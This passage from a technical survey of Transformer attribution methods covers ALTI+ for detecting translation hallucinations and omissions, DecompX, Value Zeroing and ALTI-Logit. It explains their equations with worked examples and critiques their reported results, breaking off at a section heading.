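Results from a single language pair generalized poorly. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had translators label hallucinations and omissions by NLLB-200 in 18 directions, with 144 to 197 translations in each. The languages ranged from German and Chinese to Yoruba, Kashmiri and Manipuri. Dale and colleagues scored each detector by the fraction of times it put two translations with different labels in the right order, so chance is 0.5.

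For detecting hallucinations, log-probability scored 0.79 on average, LaBSE 0.78 and ALTI+ 0.74. The external models did well for languages with plenty of training data, but most did much worse for low-resource languages, where XNLI was close to chance. The exception was BLASER-QE, a quality-estimation model built on massively multilingual sentence vectors, which was the best detector for these languages.

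The examples in *HalOmi* show that ALTI+ can miss words the model adds to a translation. The source contribution was 0.23 when the model translated a bare date and time into an invented Spanish sentence about social security. But it was 0.64 when the model added *de Representantes* ("of Representatives") to the title of a former Speaker of the House, the same as for a fully correct translation in the same set.

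Dale and colleagues also produced artificial hallucinations by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. On these, ALTI+ scored higher than log-probability (0.83 versus 0.72), reversing the earlier order. This makes sense because shrinking the cross-attention output lowers the quantity that ALTI+ measures. Dale and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about detectors from artificial data, and the warning also applies to the hallucinations that Ferrando and colleagues induced through the prefix.

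For omissions, they instead measured how much the translation used each source token on average. This version scored 0.77, the highest of any detector in that comparison, ahead of XNLI (0.65) and LaBSE (0.64). It also uses the method more directly, because an omission is a source word that the translation does not use.

ALTI+ also outperformed log-probability at finding individual hallucinated or omitted words. But it tends to flag word endings such as the *ent* in *student*, which have a low source contribution even in good translations.

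A detector based on raw cross-attention did far worse, scoring 0.53 for hallucinations. In NLLB-200, about 75% of the attention weight in most heads falls on the end-of-sentence token, but excluding that token did not help. The comparison is useful evidence for attribution in general because the attention-based detector and ALTI+ are both meant to measure detachment from the source in the same model, and only ALTI+ is clearly better than chance.

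Detectors seem to work best when combined. Himmi and colleagues rescaled several detectors' scores to a common range and combined them. On the German-English data, this gave an AUC of 94.1, compared with 91.7 for LaBSE alone. On ten high-resource directions from *HalOmi*, combining only the three detectors that use the translation model's internals gave 89.9, compared with 88.8 for LaBSE and 82.3 for ALTI+ alone.

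ALTI+ has since become a standard point of comparison. *OTTAWA* (2024) used it as a baseline for a detector based on word alignment, and *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-English translation, lists it among established detection methods. Newer competing methods use models outside the translation system. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites experiments in which large language models detected hallucinations better than BLASER-QE for high-resource languages and about as well for low-resource ones.

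### Speech and whole documents

*Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2024) used ALTI+ to follow models during training. For text, it found the same early fall and later rise in source contribution that Voita and colleagues had found with LRP. Because the two methods have such different rules, their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of either one.

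In a model that translated English speech into German, the source contribution took about 30,000 training updates to settle, compared with 6,000 for text, and it settled at a lower level. When the speech encoder had already been trained to transcribe, the source contribution settled as quickly as in the text model, and it reached about 65% in both. Alastruey and colleagues concluded that a new speech encoder is useless at first, so the decoder learns to rely on the prefix and never fully loses that reliance.

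They therefore normalized the cross-attention output and the residual in each decoder block, then weighted them 0.65 and 0.35. The BLEU score of a model trained from scratch rose from 20.4 to 22.2, almost matching the 22.4 of the model with a pretrained encoder. With equal weights, the score was 21.6.

The change clearly helped, but the measured 65% is a weak reason for choosing a weight of 0.65. The 65% is a total over all decoder layers, while the weight applies in each layer separately. If the prefix kept only 35% in every layer, it would fall to about 12% after two layers. The experiment supports the idea that the model used the source too little, but does not establish 65% as the right amount.

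Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, used ALTI+ to find out whether models use the right context when they translate a pronoun. English *it* can become *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be several sentences back. They measured the share of the attribution that fell on that noun, and on all the preceding sentences together:

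| Model (English-German) | Share of the noun | Share of all preceding sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences, given context anyway | 1.69% | 89.71% |
| Trained with context in the same encoder | 2.86% | 78.09% |
| Trained with context in separate encoders | 0.07% | 2.36% |

The third model appears to ignore the context. In a separate test, replacing the preceding sentences with random words hardly changed the quality of its translations but worsened the second model's.

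A large context share does not mean that a model uses context well. The first model had never seen context in training and translated much worse when given some, yet it had the highest context share of the three. For English-French, its share on the relevant noun was also higher than that of the model trained with context, 3.57% against 2.59%. Length partly explains the high context share, since with up to five preceding sentences in the input, equal scores for all tokens would give the context a share of around 80%.

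## 2023–2024: DecompX and the feed-forward layers

In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues, who had developed GlobEnc, published DecompX, a method for text classifiers that addresses three faults they found in GlobEnc and ALTI:

- Neither method includes the feed-forward networks.
- Both methods reduce each token's vector to a single number in every layer, because rollout can only multiply numbers.
- Neither method includes the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final vector into a score for each class.

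### What a single number loses

Suppose the vector at one position after the first layer is (2, 1), of which (2, 0) came from the word *film* and (0, 1) from *dull*. Measured by vector length, *film* has a share of two thirds. In the second layer, the classification token attends to this position through a value matrix that keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero. The classification token therefore receives (0, 1) from this position, all of it from *dull*.

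Rollout would still give *film* two thirds of the credit for this step, because it multiplies the second layer's score for the position by the shares from the first layer. Better scores within each layer don't help, because they don't record the directions of the vectors. DecompX keeps the two vectors separate, so the value matrix turns (2, 0) into (0, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

### Carrying the vectors through a layer

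DecompX writes every vector in the network as a sum with one part for each of the $N$ input tokens:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is a position, $\ell$ is the layer that the vector enters, and $k$ is a token of the original text. The earlier decompositions assigned each part to one of the vectors entering the layer rather than to an original token. Before the first layer, the vector at each position belongs entirely to the token at that position, so the parts for all other tokens are zero.

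If we hold the attention weights at their values from the actual run, attention only multiplies and adds, so it can process each part separately:

$$z_{i \Leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, x_{j \Leftarrow k}\, W^h, \qquad W^h = W_V^h W_O^h$$

The sum over $j$ combines token $k$'s parts from every position. Suppose a token's parts are (4, 0) at the first position and (0, 2) at the second, and a head gives these positions weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If $W^h$ leaves vectors unchanged, the token's part of the output is (1, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 1.5).

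The residual connection adds $x_{i \Leftarrow k}$ to this part. For layer normalization, DecompX uses the rule Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2021. The second residual connection and normalization, after the feed-forward network, work the same way, and the resulting parts enter the next layer. The method needs no backward pass, but it must store many more vectors. For a text of 100 tokens, the 100 vectors in each layer become 10,000 parts.

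### Dividing the offsets

The learned offsets in the attention block, the normalizations and the feed-forward network don't come from any token. Without them, the parts no longer add up to the model's vectors. Modarressi and colleagues divide each offset $b$ among the tokens with the weights

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_{i \Leftarrow k}|}{\sum_m |b \cdot z_{i \Leftarrow m}|}$$

and add $\omega_k b$ to token $k$'s part. For an offset of (1, 0) and parts of (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the absolute dot products are 3 and 1. The first token receives three quarters of the offset and the second one quarter, so the parts become (3.75, 1) and (−0.75, 2). They add up to (3, 3), the complete vector with its offset.

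The rule is meant to give most of an offset to long vectors that lie along its direction, and none to a token with a zero vector. But because of the absolute value, a vector that points against the offset receives as much as one of the same length that points along it. Modarressi and colleagues chose the rule after preliminary experiments rather than deriving it. Any other weights that sum to 1 would also make the parts add up.

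### A line through the origin

The feed-forward network applies a non-linear activation function $f$ to a vector $\zeta$ with one entry per neuron. Earlier decompositions could not get past this step.

DecompX replaces $f$ with a straight line through the origin and the point that the neuron actually reached:

$$\theta = \frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}, \qquad f(\zeta) = \theta\,\zeta = \sum_k \theta\,\zeta_k$$

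Every token's part $\zeta_k$ is multiplied by the same slope $\theta$, so the results add up to the neuron's true output. The original Transformer's activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. With two tokens, it gives:

| Parts entering the neuron | Sum | Output | Slope | Parts leaving the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 and −1 |
| 1 and −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

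In the second row, the token with −3 switched the neuron off. Without it, the output would have been 1. DecompX still gives this token no credit, because there is no output to divide. A word like *not* that works by switching neurons off could therefore receive too low a score.

BERT uses GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth. Its slope in this formula always lies between 0 and 1. In the second row, the slope would be about 0.02 and the parts about 0.02 and −0.07, so the token that turned the neuron off still gets hardly any credit. Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU decreases for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values there are small. They also considered giving each token its own slope, which might describe the activation more accurately, but preferred the simpler rule.

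The line does solve the problem of functions that level off. In the earlier example with inputs of 1.5 and 0.5, where both gradients were zero, the line has a slope of 1/2 and gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the same scores as integrated gradients.

### Signed scores for each class

A BERT classifier makes its prediction from the final vector of the classification token. The classification head has two layers with an activation function between them, so DecompX can treat it like a feed-forward network. The result is one number per token and class:

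$$y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_{c \Leftarrow k}$$

Here $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the score that the softmax turns into a probability.

Suppose the last linear map receives (2, 0) from the word *brilliant* and (0, 2) from *dull*. The logit for *positive* is the first entry minus the second, and the logit for *negative* is the reverse. *Brilliant* then scores +2 for *positive* and −2 for *negative*, and *dull* scores −2 and +2. A method based on lengths would give both words a score of 2 for either class.

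Modarressi and colleagues show the difference on a pair of sentences from MNLI. The model predicted entailment, meaning that the first sentence implies the second. GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words *or bolted*, but according to DecompX, these words mattered for another class, contradiction. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on DecompX's own scores, so it isn't independent evidence that the other methods were wrong.

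The scores explain logits, not probabilities. A token that adds 2 to every logit has a large score for each class but doesn't change any probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To explain why the model chose one class over another, one would take the difference between each token's scores for the two classes.

A score of 2 also doesn't mean that removing the token would lower the logit by 2, because DecompX holds the attention weights, the standard deviations and the slopes fixed. As with LRP, the scores can add up to the correct total even if they divide it inaccurately among the tokens.

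### Results on four classification tasks

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on the three English datasets they had used for GlobEnc and on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer. They masked the highest-scoring tokens of each text and measured AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The table gives the results for BERT-base (higher is better):

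| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| Input × gradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

DecompX performs best on every dataset. On SST-2, masking its top tokens reduced the classifier's average accuracy to 40.8%, compared with 57.7% for ALTI and 64.5% for integrated gradients.

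ALTI comes second on SST-2 and HateXplain but does worse than both gradient methods on MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of sentences. Ferrando and colleagues had found that ALTI did better than integrated gradients on every dataset they tested, but those datasets contained only single texts.

ALTI's AOPC of 0.416 on SST-2 is not comparable with the comprehensiveness of 0.317 in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, because those experiments deleted tokens instead of masking them. Modarressi and colleagues preferred masking because BERT was pre-trained on masked texts, so masked inputs should be less unfamiliar to it than inputs with tokens deleted.

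They also masked the lowest-scoring tokens, which should leave the prediction intact if the method is good. With only the top 10% of tokens left on SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points for DecompX, 7.34 points for the next-best vector decomposition method, and 15.6 points for the best gradient method.

In a further test, they trained a new BERT classifier on only each method's top tokens (20% of a single text, 40% of a pair). On SST-2, it reached 92.20 with DecompX's tokens, 88.30 with ALTI's and 64.56 with those of integrated gradients. This largely removes the problem of unfamiliar texts, because the new classifier learns from shortened ones. But DecompX picks the words that favour the class the first model predicted, so the selection itself may reveal the label to the new classifier.

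### How much of the lead comes from the sign

Only DecompX's scores are signed in these tests. The two gradient methods can also produce signed scores, but Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's vector, which is never negative.

The sign of a token's score affects AOPC. In a positive review that calls a film dull at first but brilliant by the end, a method without signs may rank both *brilliant* and *dull* at the top. Masking *dull* makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive, which lowers the method's AOPC. DecompX would rank *dull* last, so the test would mask it only after everything else. The same effect appears in the test on the lowest-scoring tokens, where DecompX's AOPC on SST-2 was −0.001, meaning that masking those tokens slightly raised the classifier's confidence on average.

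Knowing which words oppose a prediction is a real advantage, but signed gradients would offer it too. The experiments don't show by how much DecompX would outperform them.

Edin and colleagues provide a partial independent check. They ran eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers. The methods included LIME and two others that mask tokens, which Modarressi and colleagues had left out as slow and unreliable. They did not include ALTI. When Edin and colleagues compared two IMDB-trained classifiers on long Yelp reviews, they named DecompX the best method. Its comprehensiveness, rescaled to the range of possible values, was 0.75 for BERT but only 0.44 for RoBERTa. All the methods did worse on that RoBERTa model, and Edin and colleagues suspect that it processes text in a way that doesn't fit the methods' simplifying assumptions.

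### Which parts of DecompX matter

Modarressi and colleagues also removed one component of the method at a time. The AOPC scores were:

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without the offsets | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without the feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

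Removing the classification head hurts results the most on all four datasets, and on SST-2 it cuts AOPC from 0.627 to 0.288. Without the head there are no class scores, so Modarressi and colleagues instead used the length of each token's final vector, which has no sign. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both the head and the sign.

Leaving the feed-forward networks out of DecompX clearly lowers AOPC on three datasets but has almost no effect on QNLI, where the result on the accuracy test was slightly better without them. Modarressi and colleagues also added these networks to GlobEnc, which raised its AOPC on every dataset, but by at most 0.035. Modeling each layer more accurately seems to help less when rollout then reduces the vectors to single numbers.

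The offsets hardly matter for AOPC, and on three datasets the scores are slightly better without them. Modarressi and colleagues keep them for human readers. In an MNLI example, removing the offsets left the ranking of the tokens unchanged but shifted the zero point, so the signs were no longer reliable, and separator tokens received disproportionately high scores. Such a shift doesn't affect AOPC, which depends only on the ranking.

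The main remaining difference between DecompX without its classification head and GlobEnc with feed-forward networks is that DecompX carries vectors through the network, while GlobEnc multiplies scores by rollout. Carrying the vectors does better on MNLI (0.591 against 0.533), QNLI (0.380 against 0.354) and HateXplain (0.435 against 0.406), but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326). Modarressi and colleagues consider rollout the most important weakness of the earlier methods, but these figures only partly support this. The classification head and the signed scores that come with it account for more of DecompX's lead, especially on SST-2.

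### Feed-forward networks in a single layer

The drop without feed-forward networks shows that they matter for attribution, but not what they do. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied their effect one layer at a time in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. A feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it can't add information from other positions. But the vector at each position already contains parts from several tokens, and the network can lengthen some and shorten others.

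To divide the output of the activation function, they used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. They describe this as exact and DecompX's line as a coarse approximation, yet the two rules give the same result. The activation depends only on the sum $\zeta$ of the parts, so the integral has a simple solution:

$$\zeta_k \int_0^1 f'(t\zeta)\, dt = \zeta_k\, \frac{f(\zeta) - f(0)}{\zeta} = \zeta_k\, \frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}$$

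The last step holds because $f(0) = 0$. The result is the token's part multiplied by DecompX's slope. The two methods still differ, because Kobayashi and colleagues keep the offsets as a separate term instead of dividing them among the tokens, and measure vector lengths within one layer instead of tracing tokens to a class. Their software computes the integral numerically, but a single division could replace that computation.

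The shared rule is still a choice, and one alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. For ReLU and the parts 1 and −3, adding 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding −3 then lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, neither part changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, so the token that switched the neuron off does get a negative score. For 3 and −1, the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, whereas the line gives 3 and −1.

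Kobayashi and colleagues tried both rules on ten short SST-2 texts in BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT model. The average effect of each component was about the same under both rules. That is reassuring for their conclusions about whole layers, but the example shows that the credit for a single neuron can differ. Shapley values were too slow for anything larger. A 15-token text took more than 15 minutes with Shapley values and less than a second with integrated gradients.

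### What the feed-forward networks change

For each layer, Kobayashi and colleagues computed how much every token contributed to every other, before and after the feed-forward network. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, so a value of 0 means the scores' ranking stayed the same. They analyzed 11 BERT and RoBERTa models and two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT, on Wikipedia passages and SST-2 sentences.

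On the Wikipedia passages, the average change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2. Layer normalization changed the order more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2.

They then listed the 50 pairs of tokens in each layer whose connection the feed-forward network strengthened most. Many were pieces of one word, or words that belong together. BERT's first layer strengthened *soap* and *opera*, and *art* and *deco*; GPT-2's third layer strengthened *rather* and *than*. In BERT's eleventh layer, many pairs were the same word at two places in the text. In *Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]*, BERT's last feed-forward network strengthened the contribution of *Tokyo* to the mask.

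One of the researchers sorted these pairs into categories by hand, so the proportions are rough. The correlation between strengthening and co-occurrence on Wikipedia was only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT-base's layers, so the networks don't simply strengthen pairs of words that often occur together.

### Cancellation within the layer

Much of this change disappears before the layer ends. The residual connection adds back the vector from before the feed-forward network, and in most layers this vector is more than twice as long as the network's output. The normalization that follows undoes part of what is left.

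Kobayashi and colleagues traced the second effect to a few dimensions in which the feed-forward network's output is extremely large. The learned factors of layer normalization tend to be small in these dimensions. In the layers where BERT-base's feed-forward networks had the most effect, the correlation between a dimension's factor and the size of the network's output was between −0.45 and −0.78. When they ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest factors, about eight of BERT-base's 768, the average change due to the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

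This resembles the cancellation between BERT's two normalizations described in the GlobEnc paper. It may also explain why adding the feed-forward networks to GlobEnc helped so little. GlobEnc uses vector lengths at the end of each layer, where most of the networks' effect on them has already disappeared.

DecompX lost more without the feed-forward networks, 0.133 on SST-2. The two findings are compatible. A change in a vector's direction may barely affect its length or the order of the tokens within one layer, but still determine how the next layers and the classification head use the vector. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would require comparing the directions of each token's parts as they reach the head, with and without the feed-forward networks.

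### From classes to translated words

Modarressi and colleagues did not test encoder-decoder models, which they leave to future work, or large language models. They say they lacked the resources to evaluate GPT-2 or T5, an encoder-decoder model. They also describe how the method could handle other outputs. In question answering, for example, one head picks the start of the answer and another picks the end, and the decomposition can continue through each head.

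Extending DecompX to translation looks straightforward in principle. The encoder's final vectors would be sums of parts, one for each German token. Cross-attention would carry these parts into the decoder, where they would join the parts from the English prefix. The output layer would then give each of these tokens a score for every word in the vocabulary, so after *She*, the words *has* and *read* would no longer have the same attributions.

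The source contribution would be harder to define with signed scores. If the German tokens add 6 to the logit of *book* and the English prefix subtracts 2, the source accounts for 150% of the total. LRP and ALTI+ avoid such values by never giving negative scores. A version of DecompX for translation would have to either drop the signs or stop reporting contributions as shares of the total.

Nobody seems to have published such a version. *DePass* (2025) also carries decomposed vectors through attention and feed-forward layers and adds them up to recover the original vector, but it does this for models with a simpler normalization that only rescales vectors.

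*Why bother with geometry?* by Mickus and Vázquez is the closest work on translation. It splits the decoder's vectors into a source part, a target part and a part for the offsets. It uses a method by Oh and Schuler that replaces the activation function with its tangent, whereas DecompX uses a line through the origin. The two lines are the same for ReLU but differ for GELU. If the input to GELU has parts of 3 and −1, the tangent gives about 3.26 and −1.09 and assigns the remaining −0.22 to the offsets, while DecompX's line gives about 2.93 and −0.98 with no remainder.

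Mickus and Vázquez trained six models that translate into English. Three translated from Russian and differed only in their random starting values, and the other three translated from larger groups of languages. Using 19,425 sentence pairs, they tracked during training each part's length relative to the whole vector and how closely its direction matched the whole vector's.

These measures often changed along with translation quality over the whole test set, but the link was usually much weaker for single sentences. The three Russian models also differed considerably from one another. With the division into source, target and offsets, none of the six statistical tests found that they resembled each other more than they resembled the models trained on other languages (p-values from 0.222 to 0.503).

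Most studies of BERT generalize from one trained model, and this result is a reason for caution about doing so. It is weaker evidence against the decomposition, since the three models may combine source and prefix differently. Mickus and Vázquez measured the lengths and angles of large sums rather than scores for individual words, and they did not remove source or prefix words to see whether the translation changed.

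## 2023–2026: Value Zeroing and attribution in language models

Value Zeroing changes the model's computation slightly and measures the effect, whereas DecompX and the decompositions before it divide up vectors that the model has already computed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing to score how much each token contributes to another within one encoder layer. It runs the model's own feed-forward network and normalizations, so it doesn't need to approximate either.

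### Removing a value and keeping the attention weights

To find out how much position $i$ depends on token $j$, Mohebbi and colleagues set the value vector $v_j$ to zero in every head of the layer. They leave the attention weights as they are and compute the rest of the layer as usual. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value, the score is their cosine distance:

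$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

In the sentence *The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne*, BERT has to choose between *do* and *does*. In a hypothetical example that ignores the feed-forward network and normalization, the residual connection supplies (3, 1) at the blank, *pictures* adds (0, 2) and *Martha* adds (1, 0), so the output is (4, 3). Removing *pictures* changes the output to (4, 1), a cosine distance of 0.078 from the original, and removing *Martha* changes it to (3, 3), a distance of 0.010. *Pictures* therefore gets 89% of the total distance and *Martha* 11%, whereas vector norms would give them 67% and 33%.

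Deleting a word from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights of the remaining words. Value Zeroing keeps these weights fixed, but like the fixed-attention decompositions, it misses tokens that matter because they redirect attention. It is also slower than those decompositions because it recomputes each layer once per token. A 100-token text takes about as much computation as 100 ordinary runs.

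Cosine distance ignores vector length, so a token that only lengthens the output vector gets a score of zero. This probably matters little in BERT, where each layer ends with a normalization that removes most differences in length. Mohebbi and colleagues saw the same pattern with Euclidean distance.

### Tests on grammatical agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues wanted sentences in which one known word determines the answer. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and used half of them for testing. In the example above, *pictures* is the cue, because only a plural subject allows *do*. BERT chose the right word in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on the other half.

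The first test measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue. Value Zeroing assigned a larger share to the cue than the other layer-by-layer methods did throughout BERT, and the result held for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

In the second test, Mohebbi and colleagues used a small classifier at each layer to predict, from the model's vector at the blank, whether the answer was singular or plural. They then correlated the classifier's success with the cue's share of the score, layer by layer.

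The third test concerned faithfulness. They blanked out each input token in turn, recorded the fall in the probability of the right word, and correlated these falls with each method's scores after rollout through all layers. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning:

| Score | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Blanked-out tokens, before | Blanked-out tokens, after |
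|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector norms with residual connection and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing leads in every column, but the classifier test is weak evidence. BERT-base has only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is based on very few points. The classifier also improves steadily with depth, which favours any score that rises with depth. Finally, a layer can hold information about *pictures* that an earlier layer added, and a faithful score for the later layer would then be low.

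The faithfulness test is more direct. There, Value Zeroing has the highest correlation of the methods in the table, but 0.31 is still low.

### The objection from the DecompX paper

Modarressi and colleagues applied Value Zeroing to RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment (SST-2) and inference (MNLI), masked the tokens it ranked highest, and found that it performed poorly. They attribute this to its reliance on rollout and consider the blanking-out test too simple to have revealed the problem. In *The movie was great and amusing*, removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so removing one token at a time would make both seem unimportant. They acknowledge that the different tasks may have contributed to the disagreement.

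The point about adjectives is right for film reviews but applies less to BLiMP, where sentences usually have a single cue and nothing to replace it. The test and Value Zeroing both remove one token at a time, which may favour Value Zeroing over other methods.

The DecompX experiments suggest that rollout loses information. But Mohebbi and colleagues also applied rollout to GlobEnc and ALTI, so that loss doesn't explain why Value Zeroing outperformed those two methods.

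The tasks also differ in a way that neither group discusses. In BLiMP, the vector at the blank leads almost directly to the predicted word. A sentiment classifier has a classification head, which Value Zeroing ignores, even though removing that component had hurt DecompX most. Value Zeroing therefore has reasonable support as a score for single layers, but much weaker support as an explanation of a classifier's decision.

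### ALTI-Logit and the predicted token

GPT-2, Llama and many other models that generate text have only a decoder. They have no cross-attention, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Most of them normalize before each block instead of after it, so each block adds its output directly to the vector that the residual connection carries.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this sum to extend ALTI to the predicted token. Let $u_w$ be the column of the output matrix that belongs to token $w$. The logit of $w$ is the dot product of $u_w$ with the final vector, and it splits into one term for each block:

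$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_l a^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l o^l \cdot u_w$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding at the last position, and $a^l$ and $o^l$ are the vectors that the attention and the feed-forward network of layer $l$ add at that position. The attention output $a^l$ is a sum of transformed vectors $T^l_j$, one for each position $j$, so each position has its own effect on the logit.

Because the vector at a position mixes several tokens, ALTI-Logit divides each position's effect among the input tokens according to ALTI's shares. If $M^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ when it enters layer $l$, the token's score is

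$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_j \left(T^l_j \cdot u_w\right) M^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

Suppose GPT-2 is about to continue *A report about the Impressionists* with *has*. In one layer, the position of *report* adds 3 to the logit of *has*, and the position of *Impressionists* adds 1. At *report*, 80% of the vector comes from that word itself. At *Impressionists*, 60% comes from that word itself and 30% from *report*. The attribution to *report* is therefore 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.7, and the attribution to *Impressionists* is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The remaining 0.7 is attributed to the other words.

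ALTI-Logit's scores have signs and depend on the predicted token, unlike ALTI's. However, ALTI-Logit keeps the contributions of the feed-forward networks separate and doesn't trace them back to input tokens, so it leaves out effects that matter for grammar. Ferrando and colleagues found single neurons in these networks that favour singular nouns after *this* or *that*, and another that favours plural nouns after *these* or *those*. ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute the plural neuron's contribution to the word *these*.

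### Why this token and not another

Yin and Neubig had proposed contrastive explanations in 2022, which explain why a model preferred one token to a particular alternative. For ALTI-Logit, this means subtracting a token's score for the alternative from its score for the prediction:

$$\Delta_{(w-f) \leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w \leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f \leftarrow s}$$

In the same example, suppose the position of *report* adds 1 to the logit of *have*, and the position of *Impressionists* adds 2. The score of *report* for *have* is then 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, and that of *Impressionists* is 1.2. Subtracting these from the scores for *has* gives contrastive scores of 2.7 − 1.4 = 1.3 for *report* and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 for *Impressionists*. Both words have positive scores for *has*, but only *report* has a higher score for *has* than for *have*.

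The same subtraction works for gradients and deletion, so being able to contrast two candidate words isn't an advantage of ALTI-Logit over those methods. In translation, such a contrast would explain why a model wrote *read* rather than *has* after *She*.

### Results on GPT-2

Ferrando and colleagues tested contrastive versions of several methods on nine BLiMP sets, subject-verb agreement in natural sentences, and indirect objects. In the indirect-object task, a sentence such as *After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to* should end with *Evelyn*. For each sentence, they identified the word that determines the answer and computed its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the method ranks the word first, 0.5 if second, and so on. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 Small. "Logit" is ALTI-Logit without the tracing step, so it credits each position's effect to the token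 at that position.

| Task | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Deletion | Gradient size | Input × gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine BLiMP sets | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.546 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.363 | 0.488 |
| *this* or *these* before adjective and noun | 0.807 | 0.951 | 0.610 | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.397 |
| *hated by the teachers* or *pie* | 0.499 | 0.386 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.409 | 0.381 |
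| *also* or *ever* after *even* | 0.417 | 0.445 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Indirect object | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.111 | 0.245 |

ALTI-Logit has the best average score, but it is only slightly higher than that of the version without tracing. Tracing raises the score when the decisive word is far away and lowers it when the word is close. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, tracing lowered the score for *this* and *these* before an adjective from 0.932 to 0.615. ALTI's shares are estimates, and their errors may build up over so many layers.

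It also did worse than random scores on two of the nine sets, *also* and *ever*, where gradient size did best. Ferrando and colleagues report a similar overall pattern for GPT-2 Large, OPT and BLOOM.

These tests measure plausibility, because the word that should matter is chosen by the rules of grammar, regardless of what the model uses. Two other findings are more direct evidence about the model. ALTI-Logit tended to assign smaller contributions to the words that determine the grammatical choice when GPT-2 XL preferred the ungrammatical one. In the indirect-object task, it found large contributions in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had located the attention heads that promote or suppress the right name. They had found those heads by intervening on the model, so their evidence doesn't depend on any decomposition.

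### Logits and word alignment

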